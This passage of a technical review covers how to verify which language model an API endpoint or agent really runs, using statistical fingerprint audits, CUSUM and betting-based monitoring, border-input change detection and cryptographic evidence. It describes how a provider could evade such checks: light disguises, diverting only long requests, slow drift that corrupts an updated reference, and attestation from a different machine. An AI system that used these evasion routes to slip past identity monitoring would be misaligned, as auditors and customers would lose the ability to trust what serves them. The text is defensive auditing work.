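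An evaluator should assume by default that the adversary has read the paper describing the method. The only secrets the method may rely on are ones the verifier can replace, such as the probes for the next audit.

The evaluator should also measure how useful the disguised model remains. Suppose a genuine model scores 80 on an exam and its substitute scores 60, with these invented results:

| Disguise | False accept rate | Substitute's exam score |
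|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 60 |
| Light | 20% | 59 |
| Heavy | 70% | 35 |

The heavy disguise gets past the test most often, but customers would soon complain about a model that scores 35. The light disguise is probably the greater threat, because it makes false accepts ten times as common with almost no downside for the provider.

Tests of evasion also need to measure how much benchmark performance a model has lost. Hu and colleagues measured this for derivatives that LLMPrint missed even without an attack. The missed derivatives of a Mistral model had lost about 20 percentage points on their worst-affected benchmark, which supports the explanation that heavy damage hid their origin. But the missed derivatives of a small DeepSeek model had lost only 5 or 6 points, so damage may not explain every miss.

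The final test needs questions that the attacker did not use to prepare. An evaluator should report results separately for the original questions, rewordings of them and new kinds of question. If an impostor passes 70% of audits with the original questions, 65% with rewordings and 5% with new kinds, the verifier should focus on inventing new kinds of question.

The plan should also include partial substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed a model's answers with those of an 8-bit copy in six proportions, from none to all, and ran 100 simulated audits at each. An evaluator should report the detection rate for every proportion, because a test that detects every full substitution but misses every small one can still have a good average. Random mixing is the easy case because probes are as likely as any other request to reach the substitute. A harder test would let the provider choose which requests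 to divert.

The verifier can then decide what share of traffic must be diverted before it is worth catching, and send enough queries to detect that share. Diverting 5% of requests normally saves a provider only about 5% of what full substitution would. But a provider that diverts only the longest and most expensive requests could save much more, so the verifier should measure the share in tokens as well as in requests.

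## Running the check over time and combining it with cryptographic proof

A provider can change the model after passing an audit, so a verifier who depends on an endpoint has to keep checking it. More checks also mean more false alarms. A test with a false reject rate of 7.3%, run every hour, would wrongly reject an honest endpoint about 1.75 times a day. Across the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, that would be about 331 false alarms a day.

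*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where companies use one language model (the "judge") to score the answers of another. The judge can change too, so the companies compare its scores with human ones. Li repeated a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate every time a new score arrived. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because the 5% limit applies only to a single test run at a time chosen in advance.

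### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) keeps a running total instead of judging each result alone. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the result at hour *t*, the total is

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{changed})}{P(x_t\mid\text{unchanged})}\right).$$

With both error rates at 7.3%, each rejection adds ln 12.7, or about 2.54, and each acceptance subtracts the same amount. The total never falls below zero, so a long good record can't hide a later change. Suppose the verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 10, and the provider switches models after hour 3:

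| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Total | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 10.2 |

The stray rejection in hour 2 has no lasting effect, and the alarm comes in hour 9. If the hourly errors were independent, this rule would give one false alarm every 3.8 years on average and detect a full substitution in about 4.6 hours.

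The rule is much slower to detect a provider that diverts only some of the traffic. If the rejection rate rises from 7.3% to 30%, detection takes nearly five days on average. A verifier who wants to catch changes of that size should use 30% as the formula's post-change rejection rate, so that a rejection adds 1.41 and an acceptance subtracts only 0.28. The delay then falls below two days, with the same rate of false alarms.

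The independence assumption is the weak point. Bruckner's 7.3% is a share of models, each tested once, not a share of hours. If an honest endpoint fails because its provider uses different software from the reference, it will probably fail every hour, and the total will eventually pass any threshold. Sensitive tests find such differences nearly everywhere. In a live audit, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, which it attributed to real differences in quantisation and software. The verifier can avoid most of these alarms by comparing each endpoint with its own past behaviour every hour and running a full audit against the trusted reference less often.

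CUSUM will also raise a false alarm on an honest endpoint eventually. Another kind of rule limits the chance that this ever happens. Imagine that the verifier starts with $1 and bets every hour that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. Its expected wealth *M<sub>t</sub>* then stays at $1, and a result called Ville's inequality gives

$$P\left(M_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{at any time}\right)\le\alpha.$$

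A verifier that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the hourly test is one such bet, but it works poorly for monitoring. After 100 honest hours with 7 rejections, the verifier would have lost almost all its money and would need 88 rejections in a row to reach $20. Li avoids this by setting each stake based on past results, so that the verifier bets very little while nothing seems wrong.

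*CURA* (2026) compares the two approaches as ways to warn when a computer-operating agent's task is going wrong. The betting rule kept false alarms to 9.7%, within a limit of 10%. It raised alarms earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failures. *CURA* did not test identity, but the choice between the two methods is similar for identity checks. CUSUM seems better for a customer who mainly wants to hear about a change quickly, while the betting rule suits an auditor who has to publish an error rate.

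### What continuous monitoring finds

In their study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly samples with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if the difference passed the absolute limit described earlier and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with rates ranging from none at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. Comparing neighbouring days works well for sudden changes but might miss a provider moving its traffic to a new model over several weeks. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as an alternative.

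*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without token probabilities. It relies on "border inputs", short prompts for which two first words of the answer are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts always get the same answer, but a border input sometimes gets one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one word appears. To find border inputs, the verifier sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those with differing answers. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input.

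A single check is unreliable because, when two words are equally likely, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used up to five border inputs per endpoint and sampled each three times a day. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least as long. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

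One of the eight has a public explanation. Together AI's changelog shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Software that still requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

Border inputs show that an endpoint has changed, but not what it is now running. They are specific to one model, and a software fault could change their outputs as easily as a model substitution could. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Regular checks with border inputs could have shortened that period if the faults had affected the monitored requests.

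### When to enrol again

The verifier should re-enrol (collect a new reference) when the trusted source changes, not when only the monitored endpoint does. To tell these cases apart, it should send the same probes to both. If they change together, the developer has probably updated the model. If only the endpoint changes, the verifier should keep the old reference while it investigates.

Updating the reference with samples from the endpoint can hide a large change. Suppose a provider moves an endpoint 0.02 further from the genuine model each week, and the verifier accepts distances up to 0.2. If the verifier sets its new reference each week to the equal average of the old reference and that week's samples, the gap it measures never exceeds 0.04. After 20 weeks the endpoint has passed every check but is 0.4 from the genuine model, not far below Bruckner's median distance between different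 models. Comparing the endpoint with a fixed reference would have exposed the change after about ten weeks. A verifier that updates its reference should therefore keep the original and measure each new version against that too.

The verifier's tools can also drift. If it uses another company's embedding model to compute fingerprints, an update to that model will make every endpoint appear to change at once. Li solves the equivalent problem for judges with an "anchor set", a fixed collection of answers that people scored before monitoring began and that the current judge keeps re-scoring. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In one experiment the judge silently changed to a different version of Gemini, and the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt corrupted the main monitor as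 well, the method attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A verifier could likewise store a few hundred old answers and recompute their fingerprints every week.

### What cryptography proves

Cryptographic evidence doesn't vary between checks, but each kind proves a narrow statement. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the approximate figures below for the computation required by attestation, inference proofs, repeated execution and Web Proofs.

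| Evidence | Statement proved | Party trusted | Cost | State of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weight file | The holder of this key released exactly this file | The publisher | Minutes of computing for a large file | Signing is long established for ordinary software |
| Hardware attestation | This program ran in a protected part of the machine | The chip maker | 1 to 1.3 times normal running | Works for self-hosted models, hard to add to large APIs |
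| Proof of inference | These weights turned this input into this output | Nobody, if the mathematics and code are sound | 100 to 10,000 times normal running | Practical only for small models |
| Repeated execution | Most members of a group got the same result | A majority of the group | One full run per member | Suits small programs with repeatable results |
| Web Proof | This server sent this reply | A notary and the server | 2 to 5 times a direct request | Early tools and public notary services |
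| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a published key signed this request | Whoever controls the key and its directory | One signature per request | Working-group draft, with some early use |
| Delegated credential | An issuer states that this operator authorised this agent | The issuer | Issuing and revoking credentials | Common for apps, only proposals for individual agents |
| VET trace | Each step of a run fits the agent's declared configuration | Everyone that the separate proofs rely on | The sum of those proofs | Research prototype |

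#### Weights and inference

A publisher's signature on the hash of a weight file lets others confirm that the file is complete and unaltered. It doesn't show that the publisher trained the model, because a company can sign a renamed copy of somebody else's. It also doesn't show that a server uses the file. Grigor and colleagues point out that signing any software guarantees where it came from but not what happens once it runs.

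Hardware attestation covers part of that gap. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded into a protected area and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. A customer who knows the expected hash can compare it with the signed one. For this to identify a model, the hash has to cover the weights too, and the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise the provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another. The customer also has to trust the hardware, but researchers have extracted secret keys from such processors. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* notes that Cai and colleagues saw trusted hardware as the fallback when a provider diverts too few requests for statistical tests to detect.

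A proof of inference needs no trusted machine, but for now it is impractical because it takes 100 to 10,000 times the normal computation. An answer that takes ten seconds to generate would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours to prove on the same hardware. Chauvin and colleagues describe one system, zkLLM, that needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. They also describe TOPLOC, in which the provider keeps a compact, checkable record of each inference. TOPLOC takes much less computation, but like the other methods it needs the provider's cooperation.

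#### Signed requests from agents

Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator sign the requests the agent sends to websites. The operator publishes its public keys at a standard web address, and each request includes a header that the site uses to find them. The site then fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature doesn't show the agent's model or instructions, or which of the operator's customers is using the agent.

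The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the protocol. The group's current text, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a working-group draft in September 2026. It replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), an individual proposal by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, gives April 30, 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval. The group evidently missed that date, since Meunier and Major were still revising their proposal in August. The post also lists Cloudflare among the services that already verify signatures.

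Readers can easily mistake several related documents for IETF standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF warns in its notice on Meunier and Major's earlier architecture draft that such drafts have "no formal standing". A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), is also an individual draft. It would let operators publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

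#### Credentials that name an operator

Many apps use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act on another without sharing a password. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) argues that OAuth identifies the registered app but not the agent inside it that decides what to do. He proposes an "agent passport", a signed credential that links one running agent to a public key and an issuing authority. A chain of authorisations would connect a person to an agent, and that agent to any others it calls. The agent would sign each operation separately, with a timestamp and a nonce to prevent replay.

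This too is an individual draft. It doesn't define a protocol, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. In April 2026 he surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and reports that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, signed messages or protection against replay. Sharif works for a security company and ran the survey himself, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation. The NIST guidelines discussed earlier set rules for people who log in, so a service could apply them to the person who approves a payment, but not to the agent that makes it.

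#### VET's record of a whole run

A credential doesn't stop the machine's owner from writing the agent's answers by hand. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain. Grigor and colleagues' system, VET, is meant to let outsiders check an agent without trusting its host, the party that controls the machine it runs on.

VET starts with an identity document that lists the agent's model, its tools, and how to verify each one. A hash of the document is the agent's identifier, so any declared change of model or tool creates a new identity. As the agent works, its host collects a proof for every model reply and tool result. The verifier checks each proof, then checks that the steps form one consistent run.

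For models behind an API, the proof is usually a Web Proof. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the server, so neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents, and the host can later reveal selected parts while hiding passwords or private prompts. In tests, the overhead was typically under 3× relative to a direct call. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that produces such proofs for each decision.

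The host can still suppress or delay results, for example by running the agent twenty times and publishing only the run it likes. More importantly for identity, VET assumes that the API behaves correctly. A Web Proof can show that a server replied to a request for GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o wrote the reply. A behavioural fingerprint tests that assumption. Bruckner likewise presents his method as a complement to attestation.

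### When the credential and the behaviour disagree

Cryptographic and behavioural checks fail for different reasons. A thief with a stolen key passes the cryptographic check but may run a different model or harness, which the behavioural check could detect. An honest operator who updates an agent changes its behaviour, so the agent may fail the behavioural check even though its key is still valid. A verifier who runs both checks can respond differently to each combination of results.

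| Credential | Behaviour | Likely explanations | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Matches | The expected system, or an intruder using the same one | Allow normal access, keep monitoring, and ask for fresh approval of important actions |
| Valid | Deviates | An update, a fault, a changed model or a stolen key | Pause high-risk actions, collect more samples, and ask the operator through a separate channel |
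| Invalid | Matches | An expired key, a configuration error or an imitation | Treat the visitor as anonymous, and ask the operator to renew or repair the credential |
| Invalid | Deviates | An impostor, or an update that went badly wrong | Refuse access, keep the logs, and warn the operator whose name the visitor used |

The second row will probably cause the most work, and most of its cases are likely to be innocent. Suppose thieves steal 1 in 100 keys each year and every theft changes the behaviour. Suppose also that honest changes occur 0.86 times a year per key, which is the rate of suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring. Only about 1 deviation in 87 would then come from a theft. The 0.86 rate is only a rough guide to agents, because it comes from model endpoints and some of those changes may not have been honest. Still, revoking a key after every deviation would mostly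 punish operators for updating their software. Pausing payments for an hour while the operator replies does much less harm. If the operator confirms an update, the verifier can enrol the new version. If the operator denies it, the verifier should block the key at once and ask the issuer to revoke it.

A match in the third row shouldn't restore access, because many other people may run the same agent. A missing signature also needs different treatment from an invalid one, because most web visitors don't sign their requests and a site that refused them all would lose its ordinary readers.

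Even a result in the first row does not rule out an intruder. A thief who takes over an account and uses the same agent as its owner produces a valid credential and matching behaviour, as the people who reportedly reached Claude Mythos through a contractor's account would have done. Requiring fresh approval for important actions guards against this.
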